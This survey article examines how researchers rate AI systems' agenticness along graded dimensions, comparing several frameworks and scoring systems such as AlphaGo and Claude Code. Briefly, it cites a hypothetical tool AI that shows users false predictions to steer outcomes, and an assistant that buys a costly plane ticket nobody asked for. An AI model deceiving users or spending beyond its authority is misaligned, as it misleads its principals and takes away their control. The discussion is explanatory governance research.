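# Graded and Multidimensional Profiles of Agenticness in AI Systems

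## From tool or agent to a matter of degree

An AI agent is, roughly, a computer system that pursues a goal by taking actions of its own, such as searching the web, editing files, sending messages or steering a car. Writers agree on little beyond that. Most of today's agents run on a large language model, the kind of text-producing AI used in chatbots. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) reports that some authors call any component that takes a prompt and returns a response an agent, while others require that it use tools, make plans or control the order of its own steps. *Mind The Gap* (2026) criticises the European Commission and the EU's data protection supervisor for reserving "agentic AI" for systems that coordinate several agents. That definition would exclude a single system even if it worked unsupervised for days, but could include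 a group of models that only pass messages to one another.

Many researchers now ask how much of an agent a system is. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) uses "agenticness" for the degree to which a system shows the characteristics associated with being an agent. Researchers who take this approach usually score each characteristic separately. An older AI safety debate over whether future AI would be tools or agents shows what a single label leaves out.

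### The "tool AI" proposal

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why he would not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, a small organisation that studied the dangers of very advanced AI. The institute expected a machine far more intelligent than people to maximise a utility function, a rule that scores every outcome by how desirable it is. It hoped to work out in advance a function that would be safe to maximise. Karnofsky thought any such machine would be extraordinarily dangerous, however carefully its builders chose the function, and that the institute had overlooked a safer design.

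Karnofsky's model for a tool AI was Google Maps. The program scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The user can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. He generalised the example into two sets of instructions, one for a tool and one for an agent. Both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given the existing data D. The tool then presents the result to the user, along with A's likely effects and the other actions that scored well, while the agent carries out A.

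The case for safety depends on that second step. The tool's instructions don't include bringing about a high value of P in the world, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to deceive the person reading the screen. People could inspect its reasoning, and could test a proposed utility function without letting a machine act on it. He also expected advanced AI to take this form by default, since practically all existing software could run as a tool.

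Karnofsky considered the objection that scoring options well may require fresh data, and that gathering data is itself a kind of action. He answered that a tool takes its data as fixed and can recommend collecting more. Over time, he added, programmers could let it collect data more freely by dropping particular steps of human review once those steps had proved unnecessary. This is a sensible engineering answer, but each review step that programmers drop moves the system a little further from tool towards agent, and Karnofsky named no point at which it would become an agent.

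The institute's Eliezer Yudkowsky replied the same year in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), arguing that a superhuman planner would need much the same internal machinery whether it displayed its plans or executed them. Displaying a plan is also hard. The program has to select one explanation out of many, so it needs a model of the user, and its designer has to specify what makes an explanation good. If the designer rewards only good final outcomes, the program may show the user a false prediction because the user's belief in it leads to an outcome that scores well. A person also can't always check the advice. For example, the full reason for a move by the chess computer Deep Blue is a search tree of billions of move sequences. Yudkowsky offered these as ways a design could go wrong and did not claim that any one of them was certain.

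His other argument relied on existing software rather than speculation about superhuman machines. Most software already acts without anyone approving each step. For example, a computer reallocates its memory, a car adjusts its fuel mix, and a trading program places orders within microseconds.

Karnofsky distinguishes tools from agents by whether a person stands between the calculation and the act. That matters, but it leaves out how far ahead the system plans, how much instruction it needs and how much harm its actions could do. By his test, a fuel controller that calculates the best setting and applies it is an agent, although it can do nothing else, while a program that drafts a year-long plan for taking over a market and then waits for one click of approval is a tool.

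Karnofsky later gave the distinction less weight. He announced a change of mind about AI risk in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) and explained his reasons in a longer companion document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He had seen no AI researchers use the tool argument against the institute's worries. He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions, and now thought it might make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool. He still saw some potential in tools. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* goes further and argues that tools tend to turn into agents.

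### One task, two systems

An example in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) illustrates how agenticness can be a matter of degree. To compile a literature review with a search engine, a person types the queries, clicks on related works, reads the papers, follows up their bibliographies, takes notes and edits the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic to search the literature by itself and return a document. WebGPT, a language model with access to a web browser, could already do part of this when the paper was written.

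Both systems serve the same goal and hand their result to a human reader. The second might still pass for a tool on Karnofsky's test, since it ends by displaying a document. But the person no longer says how to do the work or intervenes between steps, and the system now chooses each paper based on what it found in earlier ones. Chan and colleagues note that the user would neither need to specify which papers are relevant nor be able to.

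Some systems could fall in between, such as one that proposes a reading list and waits for corrections before it writes. Chan and colleagues therefore decline to define agency as binary, and instead list characteristics that tend to increase it, especially in combination. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) borrows the literature-review example and speaks of degrees of agenticness, but still makes the binary judgement that ChatGPT alone is not agentic. A chatbot that can summarise a paper when someone pastes it in seems to belong between the search engine and the automatic reviewer.

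### What a profile describes

Calling one system "more agentic" than another does not specify how they differ. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) reports that the phrase is used for at least four developments: a stronger model, richer surrounding software, a longer task, and access to an environment where more is at stake. Each can occur without the others, so a weak model can have the password to a bank account even when a much stronger one has no means of acting.

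Zhu and Cai therefore write the thing to be assessed as S = (M, H, E, U). M is the model, the trained network that turns an input into an output. H is the harness, also called the scaffold, which is the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated turns, so that it receives the result of one action before choosing the next. E is the environment in which the system operates. U is the user or institution that delegates the task, often called the principal, a term from economics and law. A deployment is the whole arrangement in use, with a particular principal, environment and set of permissions.

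A profile may describe the model alone, the model inside its scaffold, or a deployment, and these profiles can differ widely. Suppose two banks install the same AI financial adviser, but one lets it recommend trades to staff while the other lets it execute trades worth millions. The model is the same, and the scaffold may be too, but the second deployment has far more direct effects. The scaffold also matters. Zhu and Cai cite work on SWE-agent, a system for repairing software, as evidence that a better interface between model and computer can change performance without changing the model.

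The AI Agent Index, a survey of thirty agents, argues that evaluating the model alone is not enough, since the risks depend on the tools and level of autonomy that others add downstream. Profiles also go out of date. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, point out that a new tool, added memory or a launch to hundreds of millions of users can change a system's profile even if the underlying model stays the same. They recommend reassessing each deployment regularly.

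### Dimensions, levels and scales

A dimension is a characteristic that researchers score separately. A level is a step on a dimension, and a system's agentic profile lists its level on each chosen dimension without adding the levels up. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, for example, grade autonomy from A.0 to A.5 on a scale they adapted from the levels of driving automation for cars. At A.1 the system can carry out a single automated task, and its principal directly oversees everything else. At A.3 it does most tasks independently but relies on the principal for critical decisions. At A.5 it does everything without oversight.

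They place a Waymo self-driving car at A.4 for autonomy and the 2022 chatbot ChatGPT-3.5 at A.2. The chatbot rates higher on generality, the breadth of tasks and domains in which a system works effectively, at level 3 compared with the car's level 2. To say which of the two is more of an agent, a researcher would first have to decide how to weigh autonomy against generality. A profile lets the researcher report both ratings without making that decision.

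People still need yes-or-no cut-offs for particular purposes. Bent sets minimum requirements that exclude basic chatbots, and grades only the systems that pass. AI Agent Index's *Further Details* lists several graded characteristics that a product must show together to a significant degree to be included. Such a cut-off still depends on a judgement about how much is enough, but readers can see which characteristics went into it.

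These levels form an ordinal scale, so their numbers do not support arithmetic. The levels have an order but no fixed distance between them. A.3 is more autonomous than A.2, and A.2 more than A.1, but the two steps may not be equally large. An interval scale such as Celsius has equal steps, so the difference between 10 and 20 degrees equals the difference between 20 and 30.

The autonomy levels are only ordered, so a comparison of average levels can depend on the numbers used to label them. Suppose one system rates A.1 in one deployment and A.4 in another, while a second system rates A.3 in both. The averages are 2.5 and 3, so the second system looks more autonomous. But relabelling the levels from 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 to 0, 1, 2, 3, 8, 9 preserves their order and raises the first system's average to 4.5, while the second's stays at 3. The first system now looks more autonomous, although neither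 system has changed. This cannot happen on an interval scale, because the only permitted relabelling replaces each value x with ax + b, where a is positive, and that preserves the order of averages.

A usable measure also has to be reliable: different raters who look at the same system should give it the same level. Raw agreement flatters a scale, since raters will sometimes coincide by luck. A common correction is Cohen's kappa,

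κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of cases on which two raters agree and pₑ the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 70 systems out of 100 and chance alone would produce 40 agreements, kappa is 0.3 / 0.6, or 0.5. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

Raters might disagree about AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give it A.3 because it chooses its moves without human oversight, although people start and end the games. Another rater could defend A.1 on the same facts, since playing Go is a single automated task. They would disagree about what counts as a task, and the wording of the levels does not settle that.

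A reliable measure must also be valid, which means that it measures what it names. For example, a laboratory could measure autonomy by counting the minutes a system runs without a message from a human. Any two people with a clock would agree on the score, but a program stuck in a loop would score high, and so would a system whose owner was away. Minutes are also equal units of time, but they may still be a poor scale of autonomy. The field is at an early stage on both reliability and validity. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that it has no standard way to classify or measure degrees of autonomy, and they present their own levels as a preliminary framework.

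### Consciousness, moral agency and responsibility

In philosophy and everyday speech, "agency" often suggests a mind. Bent preferred "agenticness" because "agency" can refer to a capacity to act intentionally within a social or moral order. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) similarly uses "autonomy" to mean automation without a human in the loop, not independent will.

Philosophers disagree about whether an agent needs mental states. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, describes a standard view on which agency requires states such as beliefs and desires that cause intentional action, and a rival view on which agency is a spectrum that begins with mere interaction. Graded profiles fit the rival view better. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that an agent need not have mental states like a person's. A robot can cross a room and complete a complicated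 job there without humanlike beliefs about the room. Someone who holds the standard view could still use their levels as descriptions of what the robot does. Consciousness, the capacity for subjective experience, is a separate question, and a profile provides no evidence about it.

Moral agency requires more than a high score. Fourie ties it to intention and inner motivation, and distinguishes it from legal agency, which is a legal person's ability to create, change or end rights and duties by acting. A corporation can sign contracts and be sued in its own name, whatever its moral standing, while a newborn has rights but cannot enter a contract. Fourie observes that a profile records how much of various capacities an AI system has, but not which of these kinds of agency, if any, it exercises.

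The most serious practical worry is about responsibility, since some critics call AI agency a myth that hides the people who build and profit from these systems. Chan and colleagues share this concern, but they chose the word "agency" to counter the belief that developers fully control what their systems do. They argue that people who rule out machine agency in advance will fail to notice when they are handing over their own. They maintain that humans remain responsible. An employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, even though the employee was the one who acted.

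The comparison shows that the two ideas are compatible, but the public or the courts may still confuse them. A survey that Chan and colleagues cite is mildly reassuring. When asked about fictional AI robots, respondents mostly attributed moral responsibility to the developers.

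## The main sets of dimensions proposed for AI systems

Since 2023, researchers have published five main sets of dimensions for scoring how agentic an AI system is, along with several smaller ones. The sets overlap a good deal, but each reflects the purpose it was designed for, and the same word sometimes means different things in different sets.

### Harms and precautions

Chan and colleagues wanted researchers to anticipate the harms of AI systems instead of only reacting to them. Their set has four characteristics:

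- Underspecification is the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal that its operators or designers set, without a concrete specification of how to do it.
- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world without a human mediating or intervening.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
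- Long-term planning is the degree to which its design or training leads it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, to make predictions over a long time horizon, or both.

The last definition is broader than its name. A climate model that forecasts temperatures for 2100 makes predictions over a long time horizon, so it would satisfy half of the definition even though it does no planning.

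The set draws on principal-agent theory, which economists use to study delegation. An agent acts on a principal's behalf, perhaps towards a distant goal, and the principal does not specify how. The agent has its own incentives and information, so the result may not be what the principal wanted.

Chan and colleagues left autonomy out because they thought it combined things that they wanted to separate. Many factory robots work for long periods without an operator but affect only the product they are making, so the paper describes them as autonomous without agency. The four definitions don't quite support that description. A welding robot acts on the world with no human in between, so it should score high on directness of impact. A typical one lacks underspecification, since engineers program its movements in advance. The paper instead cites the narrow reach of the robot's effects, which is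 not one of the four characteristics.

OpenAI published a different set in 2023. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, define agenticness as how far a system can "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments" with little direct supervision. They divide this into four components:

- Goal complexity covers how hard the goal would be for a human and how wide a range of goals the system can achieve. A program that answers questions about programming and law scores above one that only sorts the questions into those two subjects.
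- Environmental complexity covers how complicated the setting is. It may span several domains, involve many parties or outside tools, or require work over a long period.
- Adaptability is how well the system copes with novel or unexpected circumstances. A human customer-service worker scores above an automated service that follows fixed rules.
- Independent execution is how far the system can reliably achieve its goals with little human intervention. A car that drives itself in certain circumstances scores above one that needs a driver throughout.

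The purpose was to work out who should take which precautions. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an AI assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The company that trained the model could have made it more reliable. The company that built the assistant could have required approval for purchases, the user could have refused to let it spend money, and the airline could have required a human's consent. Shavit and colleagues propose seven practices for such cases, including monitoring agents automatically and keeping a way to interrupt them. They add that many or all of these practices would suit other definitions of agenticness, so little of their advice seems to depend on these four components.

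### Profiles for regulators

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel designed their profile to help regulators decide which rules suit which systems. They compared seven definitions of an agent, published in AI research between 1995 and 2024, and settled on four dimensions. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction or control. Efficacy is the ability to perceive and causally affect an environment, and its score also depends on how much that environment matters to people. Goal complexity reflects the subgoals, constraints and trade-offs a system can handle. The fourth dimension is generality.

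Each dimension matters for a different regulatory decision. Systems with greater autonomy need closer supervision, and those with greater efficacy need stricter safety requirements because they can do more damage. Complex goals make it harder to check whether a system is doing what people intended. A system's generality helps determine whether rules for a single industry are enough.

The 2025 preprint gives profiles for four systems. The numbers run from 0 to 5 on each dimension.

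| Dimension | AlphaGo | ChatGPT-3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | Waymo car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A.3 | A.2 | A.3 | A.4 |
| Efficacy | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Goal complexity | GC.2 | GC.3 | GC.4 | GC.4 |
| Generality | G.1 | G.3 | G.3 | G.2 |

AlphaGo's efficacy is low because it cannot change anything outside a simulated game. ChatGPT-3.5 can influence what people think, but it depends on them to act. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from the AI company Anthropic, could control a web browser and carry out longer sequences of actions. A Waymo car drives among pedestrians and other vehicles, where its mistakes may be irreversible.

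Some of these systems can be ranked without deciding how much each dimension counts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rates at least as high as ChatGPT-3.5 on all four dimensions and higher on three, so it is more agentic under any weighting. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Waymo car also both rate at least as high as AlphaGo on every dimension. The other three pairs can't be ranked this way. For example, AlphaGo rates higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy but lower on the other three dimensions.

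AlphaGo's score for goal complexity is debatable. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate it GC.2 because its only goal is to maximise its chance of winning, but they use the vast number of possible moves in Go to illustrate what makes a goal complex.

*Nature* published a revised version on 12 August 2026 as *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance*. It keeps the four dimensions and the four example systems. The abstract, which The Living Library reproduces, is close to the preprint's, so the theory appears largely unchanged.

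The definition of an agent changed, according to 凤凰网's *Google DeepMind团队Nature发文* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article. The preprint described agents as acting across "multiple domains", while the published version accepts one or more, so breadth is now scored rather than required. AlphaGo and a Waymo car would hardly have counted as agents under the older wording, because each works in one domain.

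The news report also describes more specific safeguards than the preprint, which recommended continuous monitoring and a means of overriding highly autonomous systems. They include complete logs of actions, hard-coded stopping conditions, an emergency shutdown, and a check that human supervisors have enough time, information and authority to take over. In one example, an agent controlling a power grid misreads a change in voltage and reroutes electricity several times before its supervisor has understood the first alarm. 凤凰网 notes that the framework still has no working quantitative measures.

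### Sets for researchers and philosophers

Bent addressed a more academic problem, which is that researchers use the word "agent" for very different systems. For example, two papers at the same AI conference both described their subject as agents. One was about several language models connected to make medical decisions, and the other was about programs trained to play games such as hide and seek. Readers could learn very little about either system from the word "agent", and tests designed for one might be useless for the other.

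Under this proposal, a system must meet three requirements to qualify as an agent. It must change its environment in a lasting and measurable way. It must pursue goals by planning and carrying out several steps, and adapt those goals to circumstances. It must also keep an updated picture of its environment that persists between interactions and influences its decisions.

Bent then grades qualifying systems as threshold, intermediate or advanced on five dimensions. Environmental interaction concerns how well a system perceives and manipulates its surroundings, and goal-directed behaviour concerns the complexity of the goals it can form and pursue. Temporal coherence means operating consistently over time by maintaining and updating memory. Learning and adaptation means improving through experience, and autonomy means operating without constant guidance, including recovering from errors.

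A standard robot vacuum cleaner qualifies, and it reaches the intermediate level on temporal coherence because it stores maps and a record of where it has cleaned. Excluding basic chatbots makes sense if an agent has to act on its surroundings, but then researchers cannot use the scale to compare them with the vacuum cleaner.

A follow-up survey by Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, sorts existing tests under the five dimensions. Under environmental interaction, for example, they include a measure of how well a robot finds its way:

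SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ).

Here N is the number of trials. For each trial i, Sᵢ is 1 if the robot reaches its destination and 0 if it doesn't, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest route, and pᵢ is the length of the route the robot took. A robot that succeeds in both of two trials, once by the shortest route and once by a route twice as long, scores (1 + 0.5) / 2, or 0.75. This measures navigation well, but a higher score means the robot is better at the task, not necessarily more of an agent. Shavit and colleagues draw the same distinction between agenticness and performance.

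In *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung draws on theories of action to propose five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality, which here means acting for reasons. They are meant to show which AI systems are agents and in what respects. Dung's set is the only one of the five main sets with a dimension for something many philosophers regard as mental.

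### Newer proposals

In *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Wissuchek and Zschech (2025) tried to build a typology that covers every kind of AI system, including those with no agency. They reviewed twelve overviews of the field, drew up ten idealised characteristics, and revised these into eight dimensions. Each dimension has four levels, from "non-agentic" to a speculative top level for general intelligence. They tested the typology on 43 real systems, using OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI research agent, to find the systems, classify them and comment on the typology.

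Proposals differ in where they place memory. Wissuchek and Zschech dropped it as a dimension because its types overlapped, and moved it into contextual awareness and self-improvement. Bent made continuity over time a separate dimension.

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) uses a shorter list of preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence. It proposes limiting agency by law and charging more for insurance as agency increases. The consultancy EY's *Simply explained* (2026) lists two primary capabilities, performing complex tasks and operating independently, and four secondary ones: generality, adaptability, environmental complexity and impact. This list resembles OpenAI's, with generality and impact added. EY's use of it shows that businesses find such lists useful, but isn't evidence that these are the right dimensions.

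### Where the five main sets overlap

The table below matches dimensions by their definitions, since their names can mislead.

| | Chan and colleagues | Shavit and colleagues | Dung | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Bent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Anticipating harms | Assigning precautions | Saying which systems are agents, and how | Matching rules to systems | Clearer research |
| Independence from people | Underspecification; directness of impact | Independent execution | Autonomy | Autonomy | Autonomy |
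| Effect on the world | Directness of impact | None | Efficacy | Efficacy | Environmental interaction |
| Goals | Goal-directedness | Goal complexity | Goal-directedness | Goal complexity | Goal-directed behaviour |
| Time | Long-term planning | Part of environmental complexity | Planning | Part of goal complexity | Temporal coherence |
| Breadth | None | Part of goal and environmental complexity | None | Generality | Part of goal-directed behaviour |
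| Novelty or learning | None | Adaptability | None | None | Learning and adaptation |
| Acting for reasons | None | None | Intentionality | None | None |

Every set includes independence, goals and time in some form, which is reasonable evidence that they are central to what researchers mean by an agent. However, the sets agree less than the rows make it seem, because dimensions in the same row can measure different things. For example, a system that pursues a very simple goal with great persistence could score high on goal-directedness but low on goal complexity.

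Dimensions with similar names can measure different things. If an inspection drone's main camera fails in flight and it switches to another way of examining the site, Shavit and colleagues would count this as adaptability, because the drone coped with something unexpected. Bent would count it as autonomy and reserve adaptation for improvement over time. If the experience did not improve the drone's next flight, the drone could score well for adaptability on Shavit and colleagues' set but poorly for learning and adaptation on Bent's.

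### Whether breadth and learning belong

Of the proposed dimensions, generality is the hardest to justify as part of agency. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel concede that it is not explicit in every definition they surveyed. Their main argument for including it is practical: a system that works across many fields can cause problems that no single regulator covers, and may be able to replace a wider range of workers. These are good reasons to record a system's breadth, but they apply equally to a program that answers questions on every subject and never acts.

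Shavit and colleagues say that agenticness and generality are distinct concepts, although greater generality can help a system act as an agent. However, two of their components of agenticness overlap with generality. Goal complexity includes the range of goals a system can achieve, and their example of greater environmental complexity is a program that plays every board game expertly instead of only chess. 凤凰网 reports an example from the *Nature* article that shows why the two need separate scores. A system managing the world's air traffic would have very complex goals in a single field, whereas a household assistant might do simple jobs in many.

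Including generality in the profile can change which system ranks highest. With it, neither the Waymo car nor Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks above the other, because each scores higher on at least one dimension. Without it, the Waymo car equals or exceeds the other three systems on every remaining dimension, so a researcher could call it the most agentic of the four without weighing one dimension against another.

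The argument over learning is older. Bent cites a standard reinforcement learning textbook for the view that an agent should be able to learn from its own experience. Chan and colleagues quote a related point from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook, that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of what it perceives and learns for itself.

But a system can act without learning. Bent acknowledges that the robot vacuum cannot improve with experience, yet it cleans the floor unsupervised and qualifies as an agent. Learning may matter more for how long a profile stays accurate, since a system that learns can come to behave differently than it did when it was tested. Whether a system learns is therefore worth recording, even if learning is not part of agency.

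### Whether an agent needs a mind

Most of these sets avoid the question of whether AI systems have beliefs and desires. Chan and colleagues ask only whether a system acts "as if" it had an objective, and Shavit and colleagues assume that people can model it as having goals, which may amount to following instructions. Wissuchek and Zschech go further and criticise the standard philosophical theory of agency for depending on mental states, since AI systems display agent-like behaviour whether or not they have such states. A defender of that theory would accept that AI systems behave this way but reply that such behaviour is not enough for agency.

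Some philosophers think agency requires more than beliefs and desires. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe a hierarchical view that emphasises the capacity to reflect on one's own motives. A dog eats because it is hungry, but a person can also wonder why they eat under stress and resolve to stop. A coding program that reviews its own plan appears to do something similar, but reviewing a plan does not show that the program has motives to reflect on.

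Dung's inclusion of intentionality is a compromise, because a system can score low on it and still have a profile. But it makes the profile harder to measure. Two raters who agreed about everything a system had done could still disagree about whether it acted for reasons, and watching it for longer might not help them. The behavioural dimensions are probably enough for predicting accidents or choosing safeguards. Intentionality matters more for deciding whether an AI system could be an agent in the same sense as a person.

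### Whether the score belongs to a model or a deployment

Researchers also disagree about what they are scoring. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that developers can choose a system's level of autonomy separately from its capability and operating environment. It defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A company could therefore sell the same model in one product that waits for the user's approval and another that the user only watches.

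Other dimensions relate more closely to the model itself. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* describes agency as a property of the system, but proposes to measure and control it through representation engineering, which reads and alters patterns of activity inside a neural network. This method might detect how firmly a model holds to a goal, but it could not detect what the model has been given access to, such as an employer's payroll.

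Scores on OpenAI's set of dimensions depend partly on the model and partly on its deployment. Shavit and colleagues note that developers raise a language model's scores by adding to its scaffold, such as a tool for running code, which helps with independent execution, or a web browser, which helps with adaptability. Efficacy depends even more on the deployment because the environment is directly part of the score. A profile can reasonably combine entries about the model with entries about the deployment if it names the model, tools and permissions that the rater assumed.

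### One coding agent on two scales

Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for writing software. It reads and edits the files in a project, runs code, and can delegate parts of a job to subagents. Presgraves (2026), in *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, scored Claude Code from documentation available in May 2026, when it used the model Sonnet 4.6. Its profile is noticeably different on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels.

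On their scale, Claude Code plausibly rates A.3 for autonomy, because it does most of a job itself but relies on the user for critical decisions. Its goal complexity is GC.4, because a request for a new feature may involve changing several files, running tests and fixing whatever breaks, with each step depending on the others. Its generality is G.3 if the rater counts research and writing as well as programming, and arguably G.2 if not.

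Efficacy is harder to rate. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel divide environments into simulated, physical, and "mediated", where the system can influence reality only through people. An agent that edits a live website fits none of these, because the website is real, the agent changes it directly, and the change isn't to a physical object. They had the same difficulty with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's use of tools and chose E.3, so the consistent rating for this agent is also E.3.

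The result is A.3, E.3, GC.4 and G.3, the same profile they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Levels this coarse can miss a lot of progress. Still, the profile describes a fairly strong agent, rated at least as high as AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5 on every dimension.

Presgraves designed a scale to measure how far a system directs itself. It has seven dimensions, each scored from 0 to 5: cognitive autonomy, temporal persistence, environmental agency, social agency, creative agency, self-awareness and goal formation. Raters score each dimension twice, once for when the system is working on something a user started and once for when it is idle. To reach level 4 while idle, a system must pass a test in which the rater removes every prompt, schedule and outside event. If the system then does nothing, it can reach level 3 at most.

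By this measure, Claude Code is a capable assistant that almost never starts anything on its own. While working, it scores 4 for environmental agency, 3 each for cognitive autonomy and goal formation, and 1 or 2 for each of the other four dimensions, an average of 2.29. While idle, it scores 2 each for cognitive autonomy and creative agency, because of tasks that users schedule in advance, and 0 for the other five, an average of 0.57.

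The two assessments differ most clearly on goals. Claude Code gets GC.4 for handling a complicated goal that someone else has set. Presgraves gives it 3 for goal formation while it works and 0 while it is idle, because it doesn't set itself a new goal once the job is done. Shavit and colleagues would agree with the first approach, since they explicitly separate agenticness from self-motivation and generally assume that humans set the goals.

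Which score is more useful depends on the risk being assessed. A company that wants to know how much damage Claude Code could do in an afternoon's work needs to know its efficacy and the complexity of the jobs it can take on. The idle scores are more relevant to whether it will start an unrequested project overnight.

Presgraves's scores should be treated with some caution. One person did all the scoring and also developed Airi, the companion program that ranked first with averages of 3.71 while active and 3.86 while idle. Airi's scores are based on about eleven months of direct interaction, whereas those for the other five systems are based mainly on documentation and are provisional. The averages also treat ordered levels as equally spaced, so the separate scores are more informative, as Presgraves agrees.

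Claude Code's score of 1 for temporal persistence raises a further problem under Bent's framework, which requires an agent's picture of its environment to persist between interactions. If an interaction is one exchange within a session, Claude Code easily meets this requirement. If it is a whole session, the answer depends on whether the project files count as part of the system. The model may begin a new session with no memory of the last, but it can reread the code and notes it saved in those files.

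## Graded definitions of agents in early AI and multi-agent research

Researchers were listing the properties that make a system an agent long before anyone built an agent on a language model. Bent traces the word "agent" in AI to a 1973 paper by Carl Hewitt and colleagues on the actor model, which treats a program as a set of independent objects that send one another messages. By the mid-1990s agents were fashionable, and one consultancy expected them to be a $3.5 billion industry by 2000. Hewitt remarked around that time that the question "what is an agent?" was embarrassing for agent researchers in the same way that "what is intelligence?" was embarrassing for other AI researchers.

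### Weak and strong agency

Two British computer scientists, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, tried to bring some order by separating a weak notion of agency from a strong one. On the weak notion, an agent is a computer system with four properties:

- Autonomy means that it operates without direct intervention by people or other systems, and has some control over its actions and internal state.
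- Social ability means that it interacts with other agents, and possibly people, through some kind of communication language.
- Reactivity means that it perceives its environment and responds to changes in good time.
- Pro-activeness means that it takes the initiative in pursuing goals, and does not only respond to events.

These researchers included social ability in their list because they expected many programs to work together. In one of the paper's scenarios, air-traffic control fails in the fictional country of Ruritania, and the computer systems of neighbouring countries negotiate to handle the flights.

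The strong notion adds concepts that people usually apply to one another, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. An agent in this sense is a system that designers describe or build using those concepts. Wooldridge and Jennings defend using them as a helpful shorthand. An engineer with a complete technical description of a computer would still not use that description to explain why a menu appears when someone clicks on an icon.

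Bent credits this paper with the first discussion of agenticness as a spectrum. This slightly overstates its contribution, because the paper offers two notions of an agent with no levels in between, and treats each property as something a system either has or lacks. But it did break the concept of an agent into parts that researchers could examine separately.

### The complaint that almost anything could qualify

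Wooldridge and Jennings worried that "agent" would become a "noise" term, and their survey includes an example of how that could happen. Yoav Shoham had pointed out that a light switch can be described as a very cooperative agent. It transmits current whenever it believes that someone wants it to, and people communicate their wishes by flicking it. This description fits everything the switch does, but Shoham objected that it gains us nothing because we already have a simpler mechanical explanation.

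Wooldridge and Jennings reserved the word "agent" for systems whose simplest consistent description requires beliefs, desires and similar mental states. This excludes a light switch, which can be described more simply without them, but it makes agency depend partly on who is describing the system. A programmer who knows how a system works may not need to explain it with the beliefs that a puzzled user finds helpful.

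A popular textbook gave a more permissive definition. In *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig (1995) counted as an agent anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Their examples include a clock and a calculator's square-root function. They accepted such cases because they meant the notion as "a tool for analyzing systems", not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents.

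Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, objected that every program is an agent if taking input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting. They proposed a stricter definition, in which an autonomous agent is part of an environment that it senses and acts on over time. The agent pursues "its own agenda", and its actions affect what it senses later. A designer can build in this agenda.

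A payroll program fails this test because its output doesn't normally change its later input, and it stops after each run until someone calls it again. An ordinary spell checker fails for the same reasons, but one that watches a person type and corrects mistakes immediately might pass. Whether a system is an agent also depends on its environment. A robot whose only sensors are cameras is not an agent in a dark room.

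The definition still counts a thermostat as an agent, which Franklin and Graesser accepted as an oddity of extreme cases. They placed thermostats at the low end of agency and humans at the high end, and conceded that the class was probably too large to be useful without further divisions.

Other researchers objected to how loosely the term "agent" was used. In *Software agents*, a survey written at the telecommunications company BT, Nwana (1996) complained that "any old software" could be recast as agent-based. One writer had counted print monitors and automatic fax redialling as simple agents. Nwana also quoted Leonard Foner, who judged most commercial agents barely autonomous, "unless a regularly-scheduled batch job counts". Bent's minimum requirements are a recent response to much the same looseness.

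### From lists of properties to dimensions

Franklin and Graesser used a table of nine properties to divide their large class of agents. They said every agent is reactive, autonomous, goal-oriented and temporally continuous, meaning that it keeps running. The other five properties are optional: communicating, learning, moving between machines, acting without a script, and having a believable personality.

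They described each feature as a dimension, so n features produce an n-dimensional grid in which each cell is a possible kind of agent. Five optional yes-or-no properties give 2⁵ = 32 kinds. This is close to an agentic profile but has no levels, so a program that learns one preference a year falls in the same cell as one that learns a new skill every hour, if their other properties match.

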